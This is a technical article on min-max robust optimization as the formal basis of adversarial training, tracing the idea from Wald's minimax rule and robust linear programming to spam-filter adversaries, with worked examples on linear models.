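# Min-max robust optimization as the formal basis of adversarial training

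## The worst-case training objective and its parts

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model to keep small, deliberate changes to its inputs from causing errors. For each training input, an algorithm searches for a slightly changed version on which the model does badly, then adjusts the model to do better on that version. Researchers write the goal of this training as a min-max problem, which is to choose the model's parameters so that the largest loss an adversary could cause, within stated limits, is as small as possible on average. The problem belongs to robust optimization, the study of decisions that hold up under the worst values uncertain data could take. Two papers considered versions of it in 2015, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the central object of study for neural networks. The 2017 paper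 traces such formulations back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

### Ordinary training

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, one of a fixed list of labels. It learns to do this by supervised learning, in which a training algorithm receives inputs with their correct labels and adjusts the model to minimize a loss function, as described in the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. The loss is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. For neural networks the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. Cross-entropy is a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in for the error count. The error count is closer to what users care about, but it jumps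 from 0 to 1 and has no slope for an optimizer to follow.

Some notation makes the rest short. Write x for the input (for an image, a long list of pixel values), y for its correct label, and θ for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The loss is then L(θ, x, y). Ordinary training aims at the parameters with the smallest expected loss:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here E is the average over the distribution that inputs and labels come from. Nobody knows that distribution, so in practice one minimizes the average loss over a finite training set instead, as Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019) explain in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*. Gradient descent does this using the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. It moves all the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, recomputes the gradient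 and repeats.

### Adversarial examples

Training a model to do well on average over ordinary data does not account for an adversary. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that fragility in a model trained this way is unsurprising, because the model did what the objective rewarded. This fragility appears as adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong.

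Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern, computed from the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, to a photograph of a panda. According to the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a human eye. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the pattern is too weak for a standard 8-bit image file to store. The cross-entropy loss on the correct label rose from 0.55 to about 5 or more, since at most 0.7% of the probability remained for "panda".

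Vulnerability to adversarial examples is older than deep learning. NIST dates early demonstrations against the linear classifiers in spam filters to 2004. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that small image changes still mislead commercial vision-language models.

### The threat set

Training against an adversary who can change inputs slightly requires defining which changes count as slight. The threat set S is the set of changes that the adversary may make to an input. Each change δ is a list of numbers as long as the input x, and the model receives x + δ in place of x.

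Most of the literature takes S to be a ball, the set of all changes whose norm is at most a budget ε. The two most common choices are the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is its largest absolute entry, so an ℓ∞ limit lets the adversary change every pixel value at once, each by up to ε in either direction. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so under an ℓ2 limit a large change to one pixel leaves less of the budget for the others. For an image of two pixels, the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ2 ball is a disc.

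With more pixels, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls allow increasingly different changes. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. A common ℓ∞ budget for 8-bit images is ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of exactly that size in all 3,072 numbers lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, but its Euclidean length is 1.74, so an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 excludes it. The same ℓ2 ball allows a change of 0.5 in a single number, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

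### The min-max objective

Ordinary training scores the model on x. Mądry and colleagues let the adversary act first:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the formula, L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss of the model with parameters θ on the changed input x + δ, measured against the original label y. Using the original label assumes that an allowed change never alters the right answer. "Max over δ in S" takes the largest such loss over the threat set S, which is the model's worst-case loss at that input, written φ(θ). E averages this worst-case loss over inputs and labels, and "min over θ" means choosing the parameters that make the average smallest.

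The max is inside the average, so the adversary sees each input and picks a separate change for it. The formula still averages across inputs, so a model can do very badly on a few of them and still have a low average loss. Since S normally includes no change (δ = 0), the worst-case loss can't be lower than the clean loss, which is the loss on the unaltered input. Increasing ε can only raise the worst-case loss or leave it unchanged.

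For a finite training set, the expectation becomes an average over N examples. The change to one image affects only that image's term, so the N maximizations are independent. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses this to write the same problem with one joint maximum outside the sum. Training on a batch of 128 images therefore involves 128 separate attacks, which can run in parallel.

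Mądry and colleagues call the full objective a saddle-point problem, a term with a stricter meaning in game theory, and divide it into two problems that researchers had mostly studied separately. The inner maximization holds the parameters fixed and varies the input to find the allowed change that raises the loss most. Someone attacking a finished model has the same task, and attacks such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) approximate its solution. A change that attains the maximum is called a maximizer, and an input may have several. The outer minimization is training, which holds the changes fixed and varies the parameters to reduce the loss. Both problems can be approached with gradients, using ascent on the pixels for the inner one and descent on the parameters for the outer one.

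The lecture notes turn the split into a training loop. Each iteration draws a batch of labeled inputs, finds the change in S that maximizes the loss for each input at the current parameters, and takes a gradient step on the parameters, with the gradient computed at the changed inputs. The attack has to run again in every iteration because the worst change for the old parameters may not be the worst for the new ones.

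### A small example

Suppose the adversary has only two allowed changes to a certain input, and two models have these losses:

| | Clean input | Change 1 | Change 2 | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.9 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.6 |

Model A has a lower clean loss than model B, 0.1 against 0.5, and a lower average loss over the three columns, but B has the lower worst-case loss. If the losses are cross-entropies and there are two classes, A gives the correct label a probability of about 90% on the clean input but only 41% under the second change, so it misclassifies that input. B gives the correct label at least 55% in every column, so it is right all three times, though never with much confidence.

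Which model is better depends on how the changes arise. If they occur at random with equal probability, the average is the sensible criterion and A is better. The lecture notes describe ordinary data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the data, as replacing the maximum in the min-max objective with an expectation. An adversary who knows the model, however, would use the second change against A every time.

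The example also shows why the loop repeats the attack after each training step. Suppose a training step on A lowers its loss under change 2 from 0.9 to 0.15 and leaves the other losses unchanged. The largest loss is now 0.2, under change 1, so a trainer who kept using change 2 would no longer be training on the worst-case input.

### What a small value guarantees

Mądry and colleagues valued the formula mainly because a small value rules out a whole class of attacks, including those nobody has invented yet. The worst-case loss is by definition at least as large as the loss under any allowed change, so if it is small, no allowed change can cause a large loss, whatever algorithm the attacker uses to find it.

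With cross-entropy loss, a classifier that predicts its most probable label can err only when the correct label has a probability of one half or less, which means a loss of at least 0.69. An input whose worst-case loss is below 0.69 is therefore classified correctly under every change in S. Each input that some allowed change can cause the model to misclassify has a worst-case loss of at least 0.69, so the share of such inputs is at most the average worst-case loss divided by 0.69. If that average is 0.07, the share is at most about a tenth, so robust accuracy over the whole threat set (the share of inputs classified correctly under every allowed change) is at least about 90%. Clean accuracy, the share classified correctly without an attack, is also at least about 90%.

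The argument weakens quickly as the value rises, and once the average passes 0.69 the bound no longer guarantees anything. Even the minimum of the objective may be large. Mądry and colleagues stress that, for a fixed threat set, the minimum depends on the network's architecture, and a small network may be unable to fit the worst cases at all. A network that reaches the minimum may also be less accurate on clean data, as with model B, and NIST lists this loss of accuracy as a usual effect of adversarial training.

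### What the formula leaves open

The objective defines a goal but no method for reaching it, and neither half is easy to optimize for a neural network. The loss is not convex in the parameters, so descent may stop short of the best ones. It is also not concave in the input, so an attack may find a change that is only locally the worst. The guarantee depends on the true maximum, so if an attack misses it, the measured loss is too low and the model may look robust because the attack was weak. Practitioners accept some of this risk to save computing time. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* notes that they generally end the inner search early, and warns that stopping far from the maximum can yield a misleading gradient for the training step. Even with an exact maximizer, an argument is needed to show that the gradient computed at the changed input gives a descent direction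 for the worst-case loss, meaning that a small enough step in that direction lowers it.

A low worst-case loss on the training set also does not guarantee a low worst-case loss on new inputs. Ordinary training has a similar problem, called overfitting, where a model fits its training data very well and other data poorly. In adversarial training the model has to fit a whole neighbourhood around each training point, and it is not obvious how much more data that takes.

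The formula does not determine the choice of S. The lecture notes call it domain-dependent and mention alternatives to norm balls, such as small rotations and shifts of an image. If S is too large, the task becomes impossible. Mądry and colleagues observe that an adversary who can change every pixel by more than half of its range can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier can label that correctly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat robustness in a norm ball as necessary but not sufficient for security, and add that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

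Several kinds of evidence bear on these gaps. For linear models, one can solve the inner maximization by hand and see exactly how worst-case training changes the weights, but deep networks may not behave the same way. Theorems about gradients, convergence and computational hardness hold under their assumptions, some of which real networks violate. Training experiments measure how well a given network resists the attacks that were tried, and direct measurements of the inner problem indicate how close those attacks come to the true maximum. The loss found by any single attack is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A certified bound is a proven upper limit on the loss over every change in S, but it is often loose. Statistical theory deals with how results on training data carry over to new data. Finding out whether the changes in S resemble what a real adversary would do requires empirical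 studies of the threat set itself.

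## Minimax decisions and robust optimization before deep learning

The min-max objective rests on the principle that a choice under uncertainty should be judged by the worst outcome it could lead to. Statisticians were arguing about this principle by the mid-twentieth century. Operations researchers later turned it into a practical method for planning problems, and by the early 2000s machine-learning researchers were applying it to spam filters and other simple classifiers.

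### Wald's rule

The statistician Abraham Wald set out the minimax rule in a 1939 paper. Jacob Wolfowitz, his student and collaborator, thought the paper was probably Wald's most important, according to MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald*. Wald noticed that the two main tasks of statistics at the time, testing hypotheses and estimating quantities, were both cases of making decisions with incomplete information.

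*Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) contains the mature theory. One of its examples is a buyer who must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods after testing a sample. The buyer doesn't know the proportion of defective units, p, which decision theorists call the state of nature. A decision function is a rule that fixes in advance which units to test and what to decide for each possible result. Wald attached a loss to each wrong decision. If a batch is worth accepting only when p is below some cutoff p₀, the loss is proportional to p − p₀ for accepting a worse batch and to p₀ − p for rejecting a better one. The risk of a decision function in a given state is the expected loss plus the expected cost of testing.

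Risk depends on the state, so two decision functions often can't be ranked. One may do better when defects are rare and the other when they are common. If the buyer knows how probable each state is, the natural choice is the rule with the smallest average risk, which Wald called a Bayes solution. He thought that statisticians often lack such probabilities, and for those cases he proposed the minimax rule:

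min over δ of [ max over F of r(F, δ) ]

Here δ is the decision function, F is the true distribution of the data, and r is the risk. In adversarial training, δ instead denotes a change to an input. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), a history of the period, describes Wald's defence of the minimax rule as timid. Wald called the rule reasonable when no probabilities are available, but he valued it at least as much for its use in proving theorems.

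In 1945 Wald connected the minimax rule to John von Neumann's theory of two-player games. The statistician picks δ, an opponent called Nature picks F, and the statistician's loss is the risk. Wald acknowledged that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, but he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did.

This reservation doesn't apply to an attacker who alters an image to fool a classifier, because the attacker does want to raise the loss. The worst case is then a fair description of the opponent, not just a cautious assumption. The reservation still applies when the changes come from a dirty lens or a bad connection.

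Wald's rule also differs from the adversarial training objective in where it takes the maximum. In Wald's rule, Nature chooses one distribution to maximize the expected loss, whereas adversarial training maximizes the loss only over changes to each input and then averages the results.

### The charge of excessive caution

The standard objection to the minimax rule is that it gives unlikely disasters too much weight. The statistician Leonard Savage, who had worked alongside Wald during the war, reviewed the 1950 book and used the decision of whether to carry an umbrella to explain its theory. With invented numbers, suppose the umbrella is heavy and leaks, so that carrying it means a loss of 6 on a dry day and 7 in the rain. Leaving it at home means no loss on a dry day and a loss of 10 in the rain. The walker can also get a perfect forecast, which adds 0.5 to the loss, and carry the umbrella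 only when rain is coming.

| | Loss if dry | Loss if rain | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Buy the forecast | 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

The minimax choice is the umbrella, whose largest loss is 7. Without the forecast, the umbrella has the lower average loss only if the chance of rain is above two thirds, so the minimax rule gives the same choice as assuming that rain is nearly certain. Wald had proved more generally that, under weak conditions, a minimax solution is also the Bayes solution for a "least favorable" distribution over the states, the one that makes the best achievable average risk as large as possible. In the umbrella example, that distribution gives rain probability 1.

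Minimax also rules out buying the forecast, because its price raises the loss on a rainy day from 7 to 7.5. With a 20% chance of rain, the average loss would be 1.9 with the forecast, compared with 6.2 for always carrying the umbrella. Savage called such behaviour "ultrapessimistic" and objected to it in particular in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. According to *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015), the crux is that a minimax decision maker may choose to ignore even extensive information.

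His remedy was to apply the rule to regret, the difference between the loss of an act and the smallest loss available in the same state. On a rainy day the smallest loss is 7, so leaving the umbrella at home has a regret of only 3. On a dry day the smallest loss is 0, so carrying it has a regret of 6. Under minimax regret, the best choice is to buy the forecast, which has a largest regret of 0.5. If there were no forecast to buy, the best choice would be to leave the umbrella at home. Wald's inspection losses already had this form, since for every value of p one of the two decisions has zero loss.

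Whether regret solves the problem is disputed. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, gives an example in which minimax regret is ultrapessimistic in Savage's sense and ordinary minimax is not. Giocoli reports that Savage also defended the minimax rule by arguing that one person always has some beliefs about the states and can act on them, but a group whose members disagree has no reason to prefer one member's beliefs to another's, and may fall back on the worst case. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, later listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the school that defines probability as long-run frequency.

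How far the objection applies to adversarial training depends on what replaces the maximum. Savage proposed assigning probabilities to the states and taking an average. That works for weather, which doesn't depend on the walker's choice. But an attacker's choice does depend on the model, so the probabilities change whenever the model does, and there is no fixed average to minimize.

The objection has more force against the list of states. If the table included a storm with a loss of 100 with or without an umbrella, both acts would have a largest loss of 100, and the rule would no longer favor either one. Letting an adversary turn any image grey has much the same effect on a comparison of classifiers. The worst case is therefore a useful guide only when the possible states are limited.

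### Uncertainty sets and robust counterparts

Robust optimization builds that limit into the statement of the problem. Its early work dealt mostly with linear programs, which are problems of choosing quantities to maximize a profit or minimize a cost under linear constraints, such as a limit on machine hours. The coefficients in the constraints usually come from measurements or forecasts and may be wrong. Stochastic optimization, the older approach, assumes a probabilistic description of the errors (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2011, *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*). Robust optimization assumes only that the coefficients lie in a given uncertainty set, and it requires the chosen quantities to satisfy the constraints for every value in the set. The threat set of adversarial training is an uncertainty set for changes to an input.

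An uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many coefficient vectors, so the requirement amounts to infinitely many constraints. NEOS Guide's *Robust Optimization* gives the step that reduces them to one. The inequality a·x ≤ b holds for every a in the set U exactly when

max over a in U of a·x ≤ b

Rewriting every uncertain constraint this way produces what Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski called the robust counterpart of the original problem.

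Consider a workshop that makes three products on a machine with 100 hours available. A unit takes 2, 4 and 5 hours respectively, so the constraint is

2x₁ + 4x₂ + 5x₃ ≤ 100

A plan of 10, 10 and 8 units uses 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 hours, exactly the capacity. Now suppose that the times are estimates, and that the true values may differ by up to 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 hours per unit in either direction. The workshop can't make negative quantities, so the worst case has every time at the top of its range. The robust constraint is

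2.2x₁ + 4.8x₂ + 5.5x₃ ≤ 100

The old plan would need 22 + 48 + 44 = 114 hours, which is more than the workshop has. If the workshop keeps the same mix of products, it has to shrink the plan by about 12%. It may do better by changing the mix, since the time for the second product is uncertain by 20% and the other two by only 10%. If a quantity can be negative, the worst case for a negative value is the smallest possible coefficient instead of the largest, so the general form adds the sum of dⱼ|xⱼ| to the nominal left-hand side, where dⱼ is the largest error in coefficient j.

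A. L. Soyster treated uncertain linear programs this way in 1973, when the uncertainty consists of separate ranges. His method guards against all the errors happening together, each at full size and in the harmful direction. An ℓ∞ threat set has the same structure, with a separate range for each input coordinate.

Few people built on Soyster's work until the late 1990s, when Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, and separately Laurent El Ghaoui with several co-authors, developed less conservative sets. El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret (1997) applied robust optimization to least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear model to data. An ellipsoid is the most common of the less conservative sets. It allows any single coefficient to take its largest error, but only if the others are correct. In the workshop, the errors could add at most 2, 8 and 4 hours to the plan. If each error is measured as a fraction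 of its largest value and the ellipsoid limits the Euclidean length of the error vector to 1, together they can add at most √(2² + 8² + 4²), or about 9.2 hours, instead of 14.

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000), Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also tested how small data errors affect ordinary optimal plans. They took 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public library of test problems, and changed the uncertain coefficients slightly. For 13 of the 90, errors of 0.01% could make the ordinary optimal plan break some constraint by 50% or more. The ordinary optimum tends to sit right on its constraints, as the workshop's plan does, which leaves no margin for error. Robust plans for the same problems were almost as good as the ordinary optimum.

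### Why the robust problem stays solvable

In a convex optimization problem, every local optimum is also a global optimum, so a method that keeps improving can reach the best answer. Making a convex problem robust keeps it convex. For any single coefficient vector, the plans that satisfy a linear constraint form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two such plans also satisfies the constraint. The plans that satisfy the constraint for every vector in U form the intersection of these sets, which is also convex. The worst-case objective is convex too, because the maximum of any collection of convex functions is convex. Both results hold for any shape of U.

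The solver still has to compute the maximum, and how it does so depends on the shape of U. The coefficients of a linear constraint enter it linearly, so the inner problem is to maximize a linear function over U. If each coefficient has its own range, the maximum is reached by pushing each one to an end of its range. If U is an ellipsoid, the maximum is a Euclidean length, as in the √84 above. If U is bounded by flat faces, the inner problem is itself a linear program, and by duality it has a partner minimization with the same optimal value. Replacing the inner maximum with this partner leaves a single minimization, in which the solver chooses the plan and some auxiliary variables together.

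The method breaks down for other pairings of problem and uncertainty set. If a constraint limits the length of a vector that depends on uncertain data, finding the worst case can mean maximizing a convex function, which is intractable in general, even over a box. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore spent much of *Robust Convex Optimization* (1998) working out which pairings have a tractable counterpart. Researchers choose the uncertainty set partly to model the uncertainty and partly to keep the problem tractable.

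### The price of robustness

In *The Price of Robustness*, Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim (2004) asked how much of the objective a planner has to give up for protection against errors in the coefficients. They thought it unlikely that all the coefficients would be wrong at once, so they gave each constraint a number Γ that sets how many of its coefficients may be wrong. The planner's solution must satisfy the constraint whichever Γ coefficients those are. If Γ is fractional, such as 1.5, one coefficient may be off by its maximum error and another by half of its maximum error.

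In the workshop example, the worst single error adds 8 hours, the worst pair adds 8 + 4 = 12, and all three add 14:

| Γ | Extra hours in the worst case | Hours the plan needs | Share of the plan that fits into 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 8 | 108 | 93% |
| 1.5 | 10 | 110 | 91% |
| 2 | 12 | 112 | 89% |
| 3 | 14 | 114 | 88% |

Setting Γ = 0 gives the ordinary problem, and setting Γ to the number of uncertain coefficients gives Soyster's. By duality, the robust constraint is still linear for any Γ. The most that the errors can add equals the smallest value of Γp + q₁ + q₂ + q₃, where p and the q's are not negative and p + qⱼ is at least the extra time that coefficient j could cause, here 2, 8 and 4 hours. For Γ = 2, choosing p = 4 and q₂ = 4, with the other q's at zero, gives 12, as in the table, and no permitted choice gives less. For any permitted p and q's,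 the sum is therefore an upper bound on the overrun, which a planner can compute without checking individual cases.

Using Γ reduces the reserve a planner needs only slightly with three coefficients, but much more with hundreds. Bertsimas and Sim proved that if n coefficients vary independently and symmetrically within their ranges, a plan protected at level Γ breaks its constraint with probability at most exp(−Γ²/(2n)). For n = 200, setting Γ = 43 lowers this bound to just under 1%. If each coefficient could add one hour, the planner would keep 43 hours in reserve instead of 200. One of their experiments involved choosing among 200 items of uncertain weight under a weight limit. A plan with at most a 0.6% chance of exceeding the limit gave up only about 1.5% of the value.

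The large saving depends on errors being independent, so that they partly cancel across many coefficients. An attacker can coordinate the errors so that they don't cancel. The hard guarantee still holds against an attacker who can alter at most Γ coefficients, but the probability bound, which covers larger numbers of changes, does not. An attacker who can change every pixel of an image is closer to Soyster's worst case, which Bertsimas and Sim considered too cautious for ordinary planning.

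### Adversaries in machine learning, 2002 to 2008

In *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (2002), Gert Lanckriet, Laurent El Ghaoui and colleagues studied linear classifiers for two classes, assuming that only the mean and covariance (the spread and correlations) of each class are known. The adversary chooses the rest of both distributions but can't alter individual inputs. The method finds the linear boundary with the highest accuracy under the worst such distributions by solving a convex problem.

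A one-dimensional example shows how cautious this method is. Let one class have mean 0 and the other mean 6, both with standard deviation 1, and put the boundary at 3. A Chebyshev-type inequality bounds the share of either class on the wrong side by 1/(1 + 3²), or 10%. The bound is tight, since a distribution with nine tenths of its mass at −1/3 and one tenth at 3 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and reaches the boundary 10% of the time. For normal data the error would be only about 0.1%. The bound is so much higher because it must hold for every distribution with these means and standard deviations, including very odd ones. Of the learning methods from this period, this one is the closest to Wald's original rule, because its maximum ranges over distributions.

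*Adversarial Classification*, by Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues (2004), modelled a real opponent: a spammer who knows the filter and can change features of a spam message, at a cost for each change. The filter was naive Bayes, which in effect adds up a score for each word. Suppose it blocks messages scoring above zero and a message scores 4. If adding an innocent word costs the spammer 1 and lowers the score by 1.5, three words get the message through, which is worthwhile if a delivered message is worth more than 3. The spammer keeps making changes only while they are profitable, and is not restricted to a fixed set of changes.

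Dalvi and colleagues calculated the spammer's best changes against the original filter and then the filter's best reply to them. In their spam experiments, the adjusted filter did much better than the standard one. But it was adjusted to only one strategy, and the spammer could work out new changes against it. The min-max objective avoids this by minimizing the worst loss over all allowed changes, including the change that is best against the final model.

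In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek assumed a spammer who knows less about the filter and sees only whether it accepts or blocks each submitted message. They showed that for linear classifiers with continuous features, a manageable number of such queries is enough to find a change that gets through at nearly the lowest possible cost. Keeping the parameters of such a filter secret was therefore weak protection.

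Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis (2006) came closer to the later formula in *Nightmare at Test Time*. Their adversary may delete up to K features of each input by setting them to zero, and it can choose different features for different inputs. This can represent a spammer who avoids telltale words or a sensor that fails. Their classifier is linear, so the most harmful deletion removes the K features that contribute most to the correct class. Suppose K is 1 and three features contribute 2.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the correct class. The total score is 3.0, but deleting the first feature leaves only 0.5. A classifier that spreads its weight and gets 0.8 from each feature has a lower total, 2.4, but still has 1.6 after the worst deletion. Training for the worst case favours the second classifier.

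This is mathematically the same set as Bertsimas and Sim's, with K in place of Γ. Globerson and Roweis used the same duality argument to turn training into a quadratic program, which a standard solver can solve exactly, and tested it on spam and handwritten digits. Choon Hui Teo, Globerson, Roweis and Alex Smola then generalized the approach in *Convex Learning with Invariances* (2007), where the adversary may replace each input with any member of a chosen family of transformed versions, such as slightly shifted digits. Their algorithm repeatedly looks for the most damaging version of each input and solves the training problem again with it included. Apart from the model being linear in its parameters, the objective is very nearly the one that Mądry and colleagues later made central to research on neural networks.

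### What carried over to neural networks

Adversarial training of neural networks took from this earlier work the idea of defining a set of allowed changes and judging a model by the worst of them. Its training loop also resembles some of the earlier algorithms. Almir Mutapcic and Stephen Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, described a general procedure that alternates between optimizing against a finite list of cases and searching for a new worst case to add to the list. They proved that it converges to a robust optimum when the search is exact. Adversarial training alternates in the same way, but it usually discards the old cases, and both steps are approximate.

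The outer step loses convexity because a network multiplies the parameters of one layer by those of the next. For example, suppose a model computes u·v·x, where x is the input and u and v are weights. If the right output for x = 1 is 1, then u = v = 1 and u = v = −1 are both perfect, but the point halfway between them, u = v = 0, wrongly outputs 0. A convex loss can't be higher between two of its minima than at them, so this loss isn't convex. The worst-case loss is still the maximum of a collection of functions, but those functions are no longer convex, so their maximum need not be convex either.

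In the inner step, the uncertain quantity is now the input to a network, and the output no longer depends on it linearly. For example, two ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise, can together compute the absolute value of x. If the loss increases with that output, x = 0.1, and the adversary can change x by at most 1, then adding 1 gives the maximum output, 1.1. Subtracting 1 gives only 0.9, but an attack that starts from a change of −0.2 and follows the slope ends there, because every small step back towards zero lowers the loss. The duality argument that made the workshop's constraint exact does not apply here, because it requires every local maximum of the inner problem to be a global one.

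These losses also make the price of robustness harder to measure. In a linear program, a planner can solve the problem with and without the uncertainty set and take the difference in optimal value as the price. With a neural network neither optimum is known, so a drop in clean accuracy after adversarial training combines the effect of the threat set with that of imperfect optimization.

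## Linear models: worst-case training as regularization

For a linear model, the inner maximization has a simple exact solution. Substituting it into the min-max objective leaves an ordinary minimization whose loss depends on both the size of the weights and the fit to the data. Statisticians have long kept weights small to stop models from fitting the noise in their training data, a practice called regularization. Worst-case training of a linear model is therefore closely related to ridge regression, the lasso and the support vector machine, but it coincides with them only for particular losses and particular ways of dividing the adversary's budget.

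### The worst change to a linear score

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results to get a score, w·x. It predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The signed score y w·x, where y is the true label, is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The loss is a decreasing function ℓ of the signed score, such as the logistic loss ℓ(s) = ln(1 + e^(−s)), which is cross-entropy for two classes.

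Adding a change δ to the input gives the signed score

y w·(x + δ) = y w·x + y w·δ

The adversary can't affect the first term and wants the second to be as negative as possible. The second term is a sum over coordinates of y wⱼδⱼ. Under an ℓ∞ budget the adversary chooses each δⱼ separately between −ε and ε, and the best choice is −ε y sign(wⱼ), which contributes −ε|wⱼ|. Adding these up gives −ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss is therefore

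max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(y w·(x + δ)) = ℓ(y w·x − ε‖w‖₁)

The workshop's robust constraint came from the same calculation, with quantities in place of weights. For a linear model, FGSM finds the worst-case change exactly in one step, and Goodfellow and colleagues used that fact to motivate the attack.

Other norms work the same way. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, is the largest value of w·δ over all changes δ of norm at most 1. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, because w·δ is largest for a given Euclidean length when δ points along w. Under an ℓ2 budget, the worst change is −ε y w/‖w‖₂ and the worst-case loss is ℓ(y w·x − ε‖w‖₂). *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any norm and any convex loss of a linear score, the worst-case loss is the larger of the losses when the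 score is raised by ε‖w‖* and when it is lowered by the same amount.

Take the weights (2, −1, 2), the input (0.5, −0.4, 0.3) and the label +1. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is 5 and the ℓ2 norm is 3.

| Budget | Worst change | Changed input | Signed score | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, −0.4, 0.3) | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3) | (0.2, −0.1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.47 |
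| ℓ2, ε = 0.3 | (−0.2, 0.1, −0.2) | (0.3, −0.3, 0.1) | 1.1 | 0.29 |

The score reaches zero at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/5 = 0.4 or an ℓ2 budget of 2/3, so the classifier stays correct on this input for any smaller budget.

The threat set also determines which weights training favours. The weights (0, 0, 3) and (2, −1, 2) have the same ℓ2 norm, so an ℓ2 adversary lowers both classifiers' scores by the same amount. An ℓ∞ adversary lowers the score of (0, 0, 3) by only 0.9, compared with 1.5 for (2, −1, 2). Training against ℓ∞ changes thus favours a few large weights, whereas training against Globerson and Roweis's adversary, who deletes features, favours weight spread over many features.

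### A penalty inside the loss

Regularization usually adds the norm to the loss, as in ℓ(y w·x) + λ‖w‖₁, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Worst-case training puts the norm inside the loss. If the slope of ℓ is never steeper than 1, as with the logistic loss, the version with the penalty outside and λ = ε is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The two can still favour very different weights. Multiplying all the weights in the example by a constant shows this:

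| Weights | Penalty inside, ε = 0.3 | Penalty outside, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −0.1, 0.2) | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| (2, −1, 2) | 0.47 | 1.63 |
| (20, −10, 20) | 0.007 | 15.0 |

All three classifiers make the same predictions and withstand the same changes to the input. Even so, the penalty outside the loss favours small weights, while the worst-case loss falls towards zero as the weights grow.

*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) derives the ℓ2 version of the worst-case loss. In its gradient, one factor multiplies both the term that fits the data and the term that shrinks the weights. For the logistic loss, this factor is the probability the model gives the wrong label on the worst-case input. It is 0.38 at a worst-case score of 0.5 and only 0.007 at a score of 5, so the penalty becomes weak on examples that the model classifies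 confidently even under attack. If the adversary can make the model misclassify an example, the factor is above one half, and scaling up the weights increases that example's worst-case loss, so the penalty still limits their size.

### Margins and the speed of training

Because the penalties fade, it is unclear what worst-case training achieves when a linear classifier can fit every training example under attack. Charles and colleagues studied this case using the margin, which is the smallest signed score in the training set divided by ‖w‖₂. This is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point, so a classifier withstands every ℓ2 change smaller than its margin. Let γ be the largest margin that any linear classifier achieves on the data, and suppose ε < γ.

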